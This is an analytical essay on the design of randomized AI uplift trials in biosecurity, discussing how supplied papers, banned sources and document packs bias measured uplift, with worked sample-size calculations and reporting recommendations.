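Models can also explain material, though, as well as find it. When the researchers asked the AI group what kind of help had been most useful, 35% of responses named explanations of concepts and 25% named finding information. One control participant working on the pathogen questions had found plenty of material but said it was far too complex to understand. A novice might therefore need a model more after being given a difficult virology paper than before. The researchers' explanation holds only if the models added little once people had the paper. That is possible, especially for people with technical training, but the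 trial offers no separate evidence of it.

### Other reasons the gap might have vanished

The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the sixth part. That section accounted for three of the ten grading criteria, so they graded participants on the other seven. Both groups had the same faulty instructions, so the error is a poor explanation for the missing uplift. If the six parts count equally and the groups did equally well on the seven graded criteria, the overall difference would have moved by 0.05 in the AI group's favour had that group met all three missing criteria and the control group none. That would have been enough to produce a tie.

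Refusals are a more serious possibility. When the researchers tested four models without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts for this task. If the AI group met the same refusals, some members may have worked for hours with little help, although they could switch models or rephrase a request, which the automated test couldn't do. An AI system that read participants' notes found that most of the AI group had little difficulty with safeguards, but the notes covered all the tasks, so that finding would barely change if several people had struggled on this one. In a sample of notes from the long task, one AI-group participant described a model that quickly looked up facts, formatted files and drafted steps, and didn't mention any refusals. Refusals probably explain some of the reduction in uplift, but not all of it.

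People in the control group may also have used AI. The study's platform logged every use of its own models but couldn't detect a chatbot in another browser. Zhang and colleagues consider cheating unlikely because most people who answered the written questions were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good results. The technical participants also earned an hourly wage, but the researchers don't say whether those participants worked in person. With so few people on this task, one or two cheaters could have noticeably shifted the control group's average.

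Only fifteen people did the long task, and the study doesn't report how many were in each group or give a confidence interval for the difference. If they split eight and seven, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.27 to +0.18. The result would then be compatible with a true gain of 0.15 from AI, and also with a substantial loss.

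The small sample can't fully explain why the AI group failed to pull ahead on the long task. Each of the three coding tasks also had 15 participants from the same technical group, and on one of them the AI group led by 0.611. A gap that size would very likely have shown up on the long task too. The AI group also failed to pull ahead on another coding task, where neither group scored any points, but that task was apparently too hard for everyone. On the long task, both groups scored in the middle of the range, with plenty of room to do better.

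Scores on the six parts don't show whether the paper explains the missing uplift. The groups tied on the first part, the AI group did significantly better on the fourth, and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. If the paper is the explanation, the AI group should have gained most on the parts that the paper helped with least, but the study doesn't report which parts those were. The significant result on the fourth part may also be due to chance, since six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

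The long task also differed from most of the others in ways unrelated to the paper. Technical participants did the long task, and they had up to 13 hours and earned credit for each criterion they met. The virology troubleshooting questions were given to non-technical participants, who had 90 minutes and got no credit in the main score for partly correct answers. The coding tasks are a better comparison because similar people did them, but they were shorter and tested different skills.

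Extra time alone seems an unlikely explanation. On most of the other sets, the AI group improved with more time while the control group's scores stayed largely flat. On the long task, the AI group's performance declined slightly over time. However, only the long task set aside two hours for learning from a source already judged to be the right one, and that reading time may have mattered as much as the paper.

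### What one task can show

Everyone who did the long task had the paper, and the study doesn't mention a similar handout for any other task. The paper's effect therefore can't be separated from the effects of everything else that was unusual about the task. In the earlier notation, the trial estimates E[Y(1,d)] and E[Y(0,d)] for this task only when d includes the paper, so it can't show whether AI access would have given any uplift without the paper.

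The paper probably reduced the uplift, given how reliably the models found the literature on their own in a separate test. The scores add little to that evidence. To measure the reduction, the researchers would have had to randomize who received the paper.

The result is more useful for the narrower question of how much these models help technically trained novices who already have the right paper and time to read it. They don't seem to help a great deal, although a sample of 15 people is too small to rule out a moderate gain. This would be relevant to an attacker who already knows what to read, but it is much weaker evidence about one who doesn't, and identifying the right source may be one of the harder steps for a novice.

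*From Protocol to Pipette* compares two 2026 trials, this study and Active Site's laboratory trial, and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The long virology task doesn't fit that conclusion neatly, because it was entirely intellectual and AI gave no measurable help with it. One small task with a supplied paper isn't enough to overturn the commentary's conclusion, but it suggests that the reading material people have could matter, as well as whether they are working at a desk or a laboratory bench.

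### Models that had to find the paper themselves

Zhang and colleagues also compared the AI group with models working alone. On most tasks where they had the data, the best model beat the people using models, which the researchers take as a sign that participants weren't getting the most out of the models. On the long task, the AI group beat the average model, but the conditions for that comparison were quite uneven.

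| Long virology task | Both groups of participants | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Key paper | Supplied | Not supplied |
| Web access | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria for the sixth part | 7 | 10 |
| Refusals | AI group could switch models | Scored as zero |

Not having the paper probably had a limited effect on the models' scores, since they found suitable literature anyway. Scoring refusals as zero matters more. If the two models that answered had averaged 0.8 and the other two had scored zero, the overall average would be 0.4, well below the AI group's 0.534. A user with access to all four would have used one that answered. The researchers acknowledge that strict parity would require them to regrade the models' answers on the same seven criteria or collect new data.

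On the question sets, however, models working alone can outscore the AI group. In molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492, against 0.253 for the AI group. But the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, while participants had to choose one beforehand. About half of the AI group said they were unsure which model's answer to trust. The AI group sometimes did about as well as the average model, scoring 0.413 against 0.411 on the pathogen questions.

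### Experts with less time

Novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score, which is probably the claim that has attracted the most attention. The experts could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, so their sources were similar to the control group's. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On the three sets below, the novices could take up to 90 minutes, at least three times the experts' limit, though they could stop early if they were making no progress.

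| Question set | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.325 |

Time alone can't explain how novices with AI outscored virologists, because novices without AI had the same 90 minutes and scored only 0.051. The models clearly account for most of the AI-assisted novices' score. It is much less clear that the virologists would have stayed behind with another hour. They trailed by 5.5 percentage points and could make far better use of a relevant paper than novices who were struggling to understand what they had found. The result supports the claim that a novice with AI and plenty of time can match an expert who has to answer quickly. In molecular biology, the experts led despite their shorter time limit, and more time would probably have widened their lead.

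## What happens when the same sources are closed to both groups?

Closing a source to both groups can widen the gap between them, whereas giving both the same paper can narrow it. If neither group of cell-culture students may phone a friend who works in a laboratory, the students with a model can still ask it a question and get an answer, while the others can only search the internet.

As before, without the friend, 20% of students pass using the web alone and 40% pass using the web and a model. Suppose access to the friend would raise those rates to 40% and 50%. The model then adds 20 points if phoning the friend is banned and 10 points if it is allowed. A trial with the ban would correctly measure 20 points, but that is twice the uplift among people who have someone to ask.

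In the earlier notation, with s in place of d (1 if a source is open, 0 if it is closed), the ban changes the uplift by

(E[Y(0,1)] − E[Y(0,0)]) − (E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(1,0)])

Closing a source to both groups changes the uplift by the number of points the internet-only group loses minus the number the AI-assisted group loses. In the example, the change is 20 − 10 = 10 points. If both groups lose the same number of points, the uplift stays the same, however large the loss.

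Banning advice can also make a trial understate uplift. If the friend helps mainly by catching the model's mistakes, and so raises model users from 40% to 65%, the uplift is 25 points with advice but only 20 under the ban.

The complaint about RAND's ban on print fits the same formula, because the chatbots had probably learned from textbooks that no participant could consult. Active Site's laboratory trial is a better case for studying such bans, because Hong and colleagues published a list of what participants could use, with reasons.

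### What Active Site allowed

The 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over the eight weeks. They attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code.

Active Site gave participants objectives and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants also had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Novices therefore had to learn almost everything about the work from the permitted sources, so the rules about those sources mattered more than they would in a trial that supplied instructions.

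| Source | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, video, suppliers' websites, public databases, online textbooks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forums, question-and-answer sites, social media | Read-only | Read-only |
| Chatrooms, messaging, email | Blocked | Blocked |
| Studying the tasks outside sessions | Barred | Barred |
| Subscription journals and print books | Not listed | Not listed |
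| Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Blocked | Allowed |
| AI answers in search results | Blocked | Not stated |

OpenAI had threatened to disqualify controls who used AI, whereas Active Site blocked AI tools on its study's laptops and network. In the exit survey, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used AI during the study, two had used it once, two occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Even if all seven had used it, and all 11 possible users had gained as much as the AI group did, the true cell-culture gap would have been about 16 points, compared with the 13.5 that Active Site measured.

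As in OpenAI's trial, everyone took the same training in using AI models, in this case a four-hour course before random assignment. The control group couldn't use what they had learned, so the course probably favoured the AI group a little.

### Advice from people

A chatbot can suggest why someone's cells are dying, much as an experienced friend could by email, so blocking email probably disadvantaged the controls more than the AI group. A friend at the bench can also spot a bad habit that the novice doesn't know to mention. A chatbot receives only the text and pictures its user thinks to send, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Neither group had in-person coaching, and the models were a poor replacement for it, so its absence should have biased the uplift less than the lack of email.

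It is unclear how much novices needed a coach. Mentors have traditionally taught laboratory workers sterile technique and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. But 55.3% of the controls completed the cell-culture task with neither a mentor nor a model, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is an unreliable protection against misuse because the simplest route requires only foundational laboratory skills. The cell-culture result supports their argument for one such skill, but the core-sequence results don't support it, since very few people in either group finished the sequence.

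Videos may have taught participants some of what a mentor would have. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text does, which would explain why both groups rated YouTube most helpful. In the control group, people who searched YouTube more were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.62 for each standard deviation of extra searching. In the AI group, the ratio was only 1.08. The models could have replaced some of what people would otherwise have learned from videos, but the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance (P = 0.38), and the link between searching and success may only reflect that keener participants searched more.

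For the DNA assembly task, having a person to ask might have helped the AI group at least as much as the controls. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four others used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

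A molecular biologist would probably have quickly caught many of the errors in those 31 faulty plans. The ban on asking for help may therefore have held the AI group back, because participants had no expert to check the model's bad advice. It also held the controls back, and the original analysis found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, though it used the same lenient count. I think the direction of the bias is unknown for this task.

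### Forums, books and journals

Active Site let participants read forums but not post, vote or comment. The AI group could describe a failed experiment to a chatbot, while the controls could only look for old threads about similar failures. This probably increased the measured uplift, but not by much, because a forum is a weak substitute for a chatbot. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and forum users would not answer that many questions as quickly. Letting the controls post would therefore have closed only part of the gap.

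Print books matter even less here. The models had presumably learned from some textbooks, but the control group had online textbooks and suppliers' websites. Hong and colleagues don't list print as either permitted or forbidden. A printed laboratory manual might have been easier to follow at the bench than a web page, but that would have helped both groups.

It is less clear whether participants could use subscription journals. The list of permitted sources includes PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and two servers for preprints (papers posted before peer review), but it doesn't mention journals that charge for access. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, lists "open-access journals" among the controls' sources, which suggests that paywalled papers were out of reach. But 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and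 many may have had university library accounts. Hong and colleagues don't say whether those accounts worked on the study's laptops.

If the paywalls kept participants from reading papers, they could have raised or lowered the measured uplift. A model may have learned the substance of a paper from other texts that discuss it, which would give the AI group some of the paper's content despite the paywall. But a novice who can open a difficult paper may also get more from it with a model to explain it, in which case the paywalls would hide some of the uplift. Probably neither effect was large in this trial, because suppliers and video channels explain standard techniques for free, and the people who most needed paywalled papers would be those attempting something more unusual.

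### AI answers in the search results

Active Site blocked the AI-written answers in search results for the control group. Unlike the ban on email, this rule took a source away from the controls while the AI group had a much stronger one. Whether this biased the result depends on which question the trial is meant to answer.

Suppose that 20% of students pass with older search engines, 25% pass with current ones that add AI summaries, and 40% pass with a chatbot. The chatbot raises the pass rate by 20 points compared with older search and 15 points compared with current search. Someone estimating how much generative AI as a whole has changed the risk needs the 20-point difference. A company deciding whether to withhold one chatbot needs the 15-point difference, because people without the chatbot will still see the summaries.

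Active Site measured the first of these quantities, which is sensible for a study of generative AI in general, but that quantity would overstate what a company could achieve by withholding a single product. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, people who evaluate AI mostly use "uplift" for any change that access to AI makes in what a person can do. That description fits both the 20 and the 15, so two readers could take the same figure to mean different things.

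### The results

| Outcome | AI group | Control group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the AI group. For the core sequence, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time if the models made no difference.

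The cell-culture result is the most suggestive. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of AI users succeeded, compared with 62.5% of controls, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison excludes people who dropped out after learning their group, so it is a little less trustworthy than the comparison of all participants.

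Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it makes better use of the data than analyzing the core sequence alone.

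### How much bias could the result be hiding?

A near-null result is unlikely to contain a large upward bias. If closing the sources had inflated the uplift on the core sequence by ten points, the AI group would have finished about 11 points behind the controls with those sources open. That would mean a chatbot seriously hinders people who can also ask a person for help, which is hard to believe.

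A smaller bias is easier to imagine. The 95% confidence interval for the core-sequence difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so the trial could have missed a bias of a few points. The bias could be larger for cell culture, where the controls might have closed a good part of the 13.5-point gap if they could have emailed someone who cultures cells professionally.

Correcting an upward bias would only make a modest estimate smaller, which is fairly reassuring for anyone worried that the trial exaggerates the danger. It doesn't address the worry that the trial understates the danger. Advice from people might have helped AI users correct their models' mistakes, as in the DNA task. It might also have led to enough successes to reveal a difference between the groups, which is hard to detect very well in a task that more than nine in ten people fail.

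The low success rates seriously limit the whole trial. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At the actual control rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and subject experts beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% for the controls and 27% for the AI group.

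The 17 virologists in that survey made the least accurate predictions. Their median prediction was that 30% of the controls would finish. Perhaps people who learned laboratory work alongside colleagues underestimate how much those colleagues helped. If so, the lack of human advice mattered more than the cell-culture result suggests. But 17 people are too few to rely on, and they may just have misjudged the tasks or the eight-week limit.

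Asking participants what they missed wouldn't settle the question either. Between weeks two and eight, the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while participants who had a model became less convinced that it helped.

### Would a real attacker have anyone to ask?

Hong and colleagues defend the restrictions as a way to simulate a novice who learns laboratory skills without outside help. If the person of concern has nobody to ask, banning advice makes the trial more realistic, and the trial measures the right gap. This is a reasonable defence of the ban on human help, because an attacker has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

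I think the argument that a secretive novice would avoid these sources anyway applies to fewer questions than it seems to. Keeping ordinary cells alive is routine work in thousands of laboratories, so a question about it wouldn't reveal his purpose. He could post it under a false name, send it to a supplier's help desk, or buy a textbook. The argument works best for questions that would reveal what he was doing, and the trial's harmless tasks raised few of those.

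The ban on studying between sessions, which limited both groups to 156 hours, also makes the trial less realistic, because a determined attacker could read all evening. Controls may have needed the extra reading more, but without the ban the AI group could also have used its models in the evenings, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Active Site could do little to enforce the rule once people went home. Half the participants came from biological fields and probably knew somebody who had worked in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues report how many controls admitted using AI, but not whether anyone in either group asked a friend for help.

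In other respects the trial gave people more than an isolated novice would have. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, so the trial didn't test whether a model would be more or less useful for obtaining them. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. He also stresses that this trial covers only the threat from novices, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run.

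### Newer models

The models date from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that those models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written prompts much less well. They expect that later trials could find more uplift. Parry and colleagues' forecasters were more cautious. After learning the results, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI group's success on the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

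Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money to repeating a trial of this size. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million and the labor at more than a year's work for a team of four. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the 2025 trial as its randomized evidence on novices in the laboratory, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work.

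Better models would also make the closed sources matter more. A model that gives reliable advice is a closer replacement for phoning a friend, so banning those calls would hurt the AI group less and the controls just as much. If a repeat under the same rules found a gap of 15 points, some of that gap might exist only because the controls had nobody to ask, and the argument that a small result leaves little room for bias would no longer apply.

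## How could a trial separate the AI's contribution from that of the documents?

None of the trials described so far randomly assigned documents to participants. To learn what the documents contributed, organisers have to vary who gets them, or at least trace where the answers came from. Five designs would do this, and they differ widely in cost.

In the cell-culture example, 20% of students pass with the ordinary web, 35% with the web and a folder of papers, 40% with the web and a model, and 50% with all three.

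### The same pack for both groups

An expert who hasn't seen the model's answers puts together a pack of the papers and web pages that a competent person would want, and fixes its contents before the trial starts. A few people without AI try the pack first, because a page that almost states the answer would let everyone pass and leave no uplift to measure. The organisers then give everyone the pack and randomly assign who also gets the model.

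Both groups also need similar ways to find information in the document pack. If the model can search the pack, the control group should have a search box for it. The AI group should be allowed to paste pages into the chat, since explaining difficult papers is part of the help a model provides.

In the example, the trial compares 50% with 35% and finds an uplift of 15 percentage points, which is the model's effect on people who already have good sources. Because everyone has the pack, the trial can't measure how much the model helps people without it, or how much of that help comes from finding papers.

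### A third group with the pack but no AI

In this design, the organisers keep the usual two groups and add a third that has the internet and the expert's pack of documents but no model. The AI group uses the product as customers would get it, including any retrieval tool.

If the model can't search, the pass rates are 20% for the internet-only group, 40% for the AI group and 35% for the pack group. The model adds 20 points over the internet alone, but a good document pack would have added 15 without any AI. If the product can search and finds the same papers by itself, the AI group's pass rate is 50%, which is 30 points above the internet-only group and 15 above the pack group. Including a pack group would have made a positive result in Meta's trial much easier to interpret.

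But the AI group's lead over the pack group could come from the model explaining papers well or from it finding better papers than the expert did. If the model can't search, nobody in the trial has both the model and the pack, so the organisers don't learn whether the model helps less once people have good documents.

### Randomizing the AI and the documents separately

In a two-by-two trial, the organisers toss one coin to decide whether a participant gets the model and another to decide whether they get the pack. This produces four groups, so a single trial gives all four pass rates. From these, the organisers can calculate the model's effect without the pack (20 points) and with it (15), and the pack's effect without the model (15) and with it (10).

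A search tool can undermine this comparison. If the model finds the papers for users who didn't get the pack, their pass rate rises from 40% to 50%, and the pack appears to give model users no benefit. That result is accurate for the model with its search tool, but it no longer shows what the model does without the papers. To keep the documents fixed, the organisers would have to switch off the model's search or block its access to those papers.

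### Passing on what the AI retrieved

Another option is to give each control participant the documents that the AI found for a similar participant in the AI group. The organisers pair people with similar backgrounds and toss a coin to decide which of them gets the model. Software saves each page or paper that the model retrieves and sends a copy to the other person at the same point in the task, without the model's summaries or explanations.

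If the model always finds the key papers, and 50% of AI users pass compared with 35% of their partners, then the model adds 15 percentage points beyond the documents it found. If 20% of an internet-only group also pass, the product's total uplift is 30 points, with 15 from the papers and 15 from everything else the model does.

The papers accounted for only 10 of those points in the earlier split. They account for more in this trial because they go to students without a model, who benefit more from them.

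The main practical problem is that the documents were retrieved for somebody else's questions, so a partner who is struggling with contamination may receive a page on feeding schedules. Such mismatches hold the control group back and make the model look more helpful than it is. Organisers also have to choose between sending whole papers and sending only the passages the software picked out, which would save the partner much of the reading. Commercial products may not show every page they used.

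### Checking the answers afterwards

The cheapest design needs no extra participants. Graders list the facts that earned the AI group its points, and searchers without AI look for each one in the control group's permitted sources. If they find a fact only behind a paywall, or not at all, that may indicate a breach of information parity.

Facts are much easier to find when you already know them. A searcher who has been told the correct feeding schedule can confirm it in a minute, while a student who doesn't realise that cell lines differ may never look it up. A fairer test would give searchers the original question and the control group's time limit. If 18 out of 20 then find the fact, missing documents are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. If only two find it, the AI group's extra points may have come from the AI's searches or from its training.

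This check can't produce an uplift figure, because nobody redoes the task with different documents, but organisers can run it on an old trial if they kept good records. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping activity logs, screen recordings and chat logs. These would also show whether control participants opened a page containing the fact but didn't use it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that watching people work with an AI has uses beyond testing hypotheses.

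### How many people each comparison needs

The figures below assume 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. If the true difference is as large as stated, the trial has an 80% chance of finding it. If there is no difference, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For pass rates p and q, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from the chosen power and test. For 20% against 40%, the square brackets contain 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. Dividing 0.40 by 0.04 gives 10, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 78.5, which rounds up to 79 people.

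| Comparison | Pass rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Model and pack against neither | 50% and 20% | 36 |
| Model against no model, nobody has the pack | 40% and 20% | 79 |
| Pack against no pack, nobody has the model | 35% and 20% | 136 |
| Model against no model, everybody has the pack | 50% and 35% | 167 |
| Pack against no pack, everybody has the model | 50% and 40% | 385 |
| Model alone against pack alone | 40% and 35% | 1,468 |

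Giving the document pack only to the AI group is unfair, but it requires the fewest participants because the extra documents widen the gap between the groups. Such a trial needs 72 people in total, while one that gives the pack to both groups needs 334. A trial that passes retrieved documents on to partners also needs about 334, or somewhat fewer if partners tend to get similar results.

Adding a third group brings the total to 408 people if the organisers only want to compare the model and the pack each with the internet. If the AI group's product can search, 501 people would be enough to compare it with the pack as well. A two-by-two trial needs 668 people to measure the model's effect both with and without the pack.

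Testing the interaction, which is the difference between those two effects, requires far more participants. Suppose N people are split evenly among the four groups and individual results have variance σ². Each group's average then has variance 4σ²/N.

The model's main effect is the average of its effects with and without the pack. It combines four group averages and halves the result, so its variance is ¼ × 4 × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, without the halving, so its variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N and its margin of error is twice as wide. Since margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of participants, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people.

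*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same multiple. In the example, however, the interaction is only 5 points and the main effect is 17.5, so a trial needs about 230 people to detect the main effect and about 11,000 to detect the interaction. The sensible reason to run a two-by-two trial is to estimate the model's effect with and without the pack, though the estimated difference between those two effects will be very uncertain.

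### How published trials compare

Paskov and colleagues report a median of 110 participants across the 16 studies they discussed with practitioners, and only three had more than 1,000. OpenAI had 25 people in each group. The biology part of Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, had groups of 45, 45 and 49. Active Site's groups of 77 and 76 were almost large enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 40%, but would distinguish 35% from 50% only about half the time.

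These totals are also on the low side because they don't account for dropouts or correct for testing several comparisons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the required group size from 167 people to 283.

Trials can use fewer participants if they grade performance on a scale and give each person several tasks. Each student could do four short tasks, one under each combination of model and pack, so that the organisers can compare the same student's scores across combinations. Every task would need its own pack, because students would remember what they had read in earlier ones. This would work for planning or written questions, but hardly for eight weeks of laboratory work.

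### A precedent from medicine

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The researchers calculated that, with several graded cases per doctor, 50 doctors would be enough to detect a difference of 8 percentage points.

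The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so neither a search engine nor the model's training could simply supply the answers.

Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%. The model available to the doctors could score much higher than they did, so a shortage of information doesn't explain why they gained so little from it.

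*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The review also notes that the result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so it isn't evidence that the two groups performed equally well.

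The trial resembles the same-pack design, except that doctors already know their reference sources well, while novices would be seeing the pack for the first time. Like that design, it cannot show whether having reference sources reduced what GPT-4 could add, because all the doctors had them.

A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, used the same comparison with 92 doctors and five new cases. *From Tool to Teammate* addressed the gap between the doctors and the model working alone by testing a custom version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with clinicians.

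Recent uplift trials have also varied access to AI but not to documents. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. Amazon's study had three groups, which differed in whether and when people got the model.

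### What published guidance says about the control group

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has an appendix on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends disclosing which models the AI group had, whether safeguards were on, and what extra tools came with them. For the control group, its reporting advice covers cheating and contamination but not which sources were permitted. Yet the standard's template for expert scores on written tests has a blank for the tools and resources the experts could use. Adding that blank to the advice on uplift studies would be an easy improvement.

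The appendix also warns that training only the AI group to use AI could teach that group some biology, and suggests training both groups.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes closest to requiring information parity. It recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled, matching the groups' "information access", and keeping all other conditions identical. It leaves unclear whether a model's search tool counts as part of the AI or as information access that the control group should also have.

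Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they wanted standard sets of control resources for common settings such as academic research. A set for biosecurity could specify a search engine without AI answers, a list of databases, access to particular journals and a cut-off date. Using the same set would make trials easier to compare, but a badly chosen set would bias every trial that used it in the same way.

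Industry descriptions can be much vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is funding a large laboratory trial with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the control group as having "internet-only access".

### Objections to document packs

Most novices would never get a document pack compiled by an expert. This is a good reason to keep the internet-only group, but organisers could still add a group that gets the pack. They could also build a more realistic pack by asking several people to search for a day without AI and pooling what they find.

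Security is a more serious problem. Each paper in a pack may be public, but choosing the important ones and putting them in one place is much of the help an AI might give in an uplift trial. If the pack leaked, the organisers would have given that help to anyone who obtained it.

Harmless stand-in tasks, like Active Site's, avoid most of this danger. For more sensitive tasks, participants could read the pack on locked devices under supervision, and the organisers could delete it afterwards. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, says institutions lack clear guidance on disclosing hazardous biological information and offers a toolkit for such decisions. Ideally, organisers would do that kind of review before assembling a pack, so that they could still decide against making one.

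Researchers also don't need to publish the list of papers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers omit details that could help people defeat a model's safeguards, provided they share them with an outside body such as a government institute. Researchers could do the same with the contents of a pack. For a truly dangerous agent, though, a more precise estimate probably doesn't justify creating the pack at all. Checking answers afterwards is safer, but researchers would need to protect the list of facts too.

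Larger trials expose more people to sensitive material. A two-by-two trial of 668 people would give 334 of them the model, compared with 36 in the small, unfair trial. This matters little if the tasks are harmless, but if they are sensitive it is a reason to add a third group whose members never use the model, or to give each person several short tasks. A trial that is too small also exposes people to the material, and the organisers may learn nothing from it.

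Finally, a pack goes out of date. A model that can search will find papers published after the organisers fixed the list, and some of its uplift will come from those papers. But the internet changes too, often during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that shifting baselines create a "boiling frog" problem, in which small steps hide a large change in what people can do. A pack fixed at a known date gives later trials a constant baseline, as long as they also include a group using the current internet.

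### What a trial report should disclose

Practitioners complained to Paskov and colleagues that published accounts often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. To judge information parity, readers need to know:

- which comparison the organisers chose before the trial, and whether the AI's search tools count as part of the AI
- what each group could consult, including subscription journals and AI answers in search results
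- which documents the organisers gave to participants or loaded into the model, or at least how many there were, who chose them and how
- what the model could search, and whether it refused requests
- how the organisers enforced the rules, and how many people broke them
- how long people had, how long they took, and what each group opened
- the size of each group and its score, with margins of error, as well as the difference or ratio
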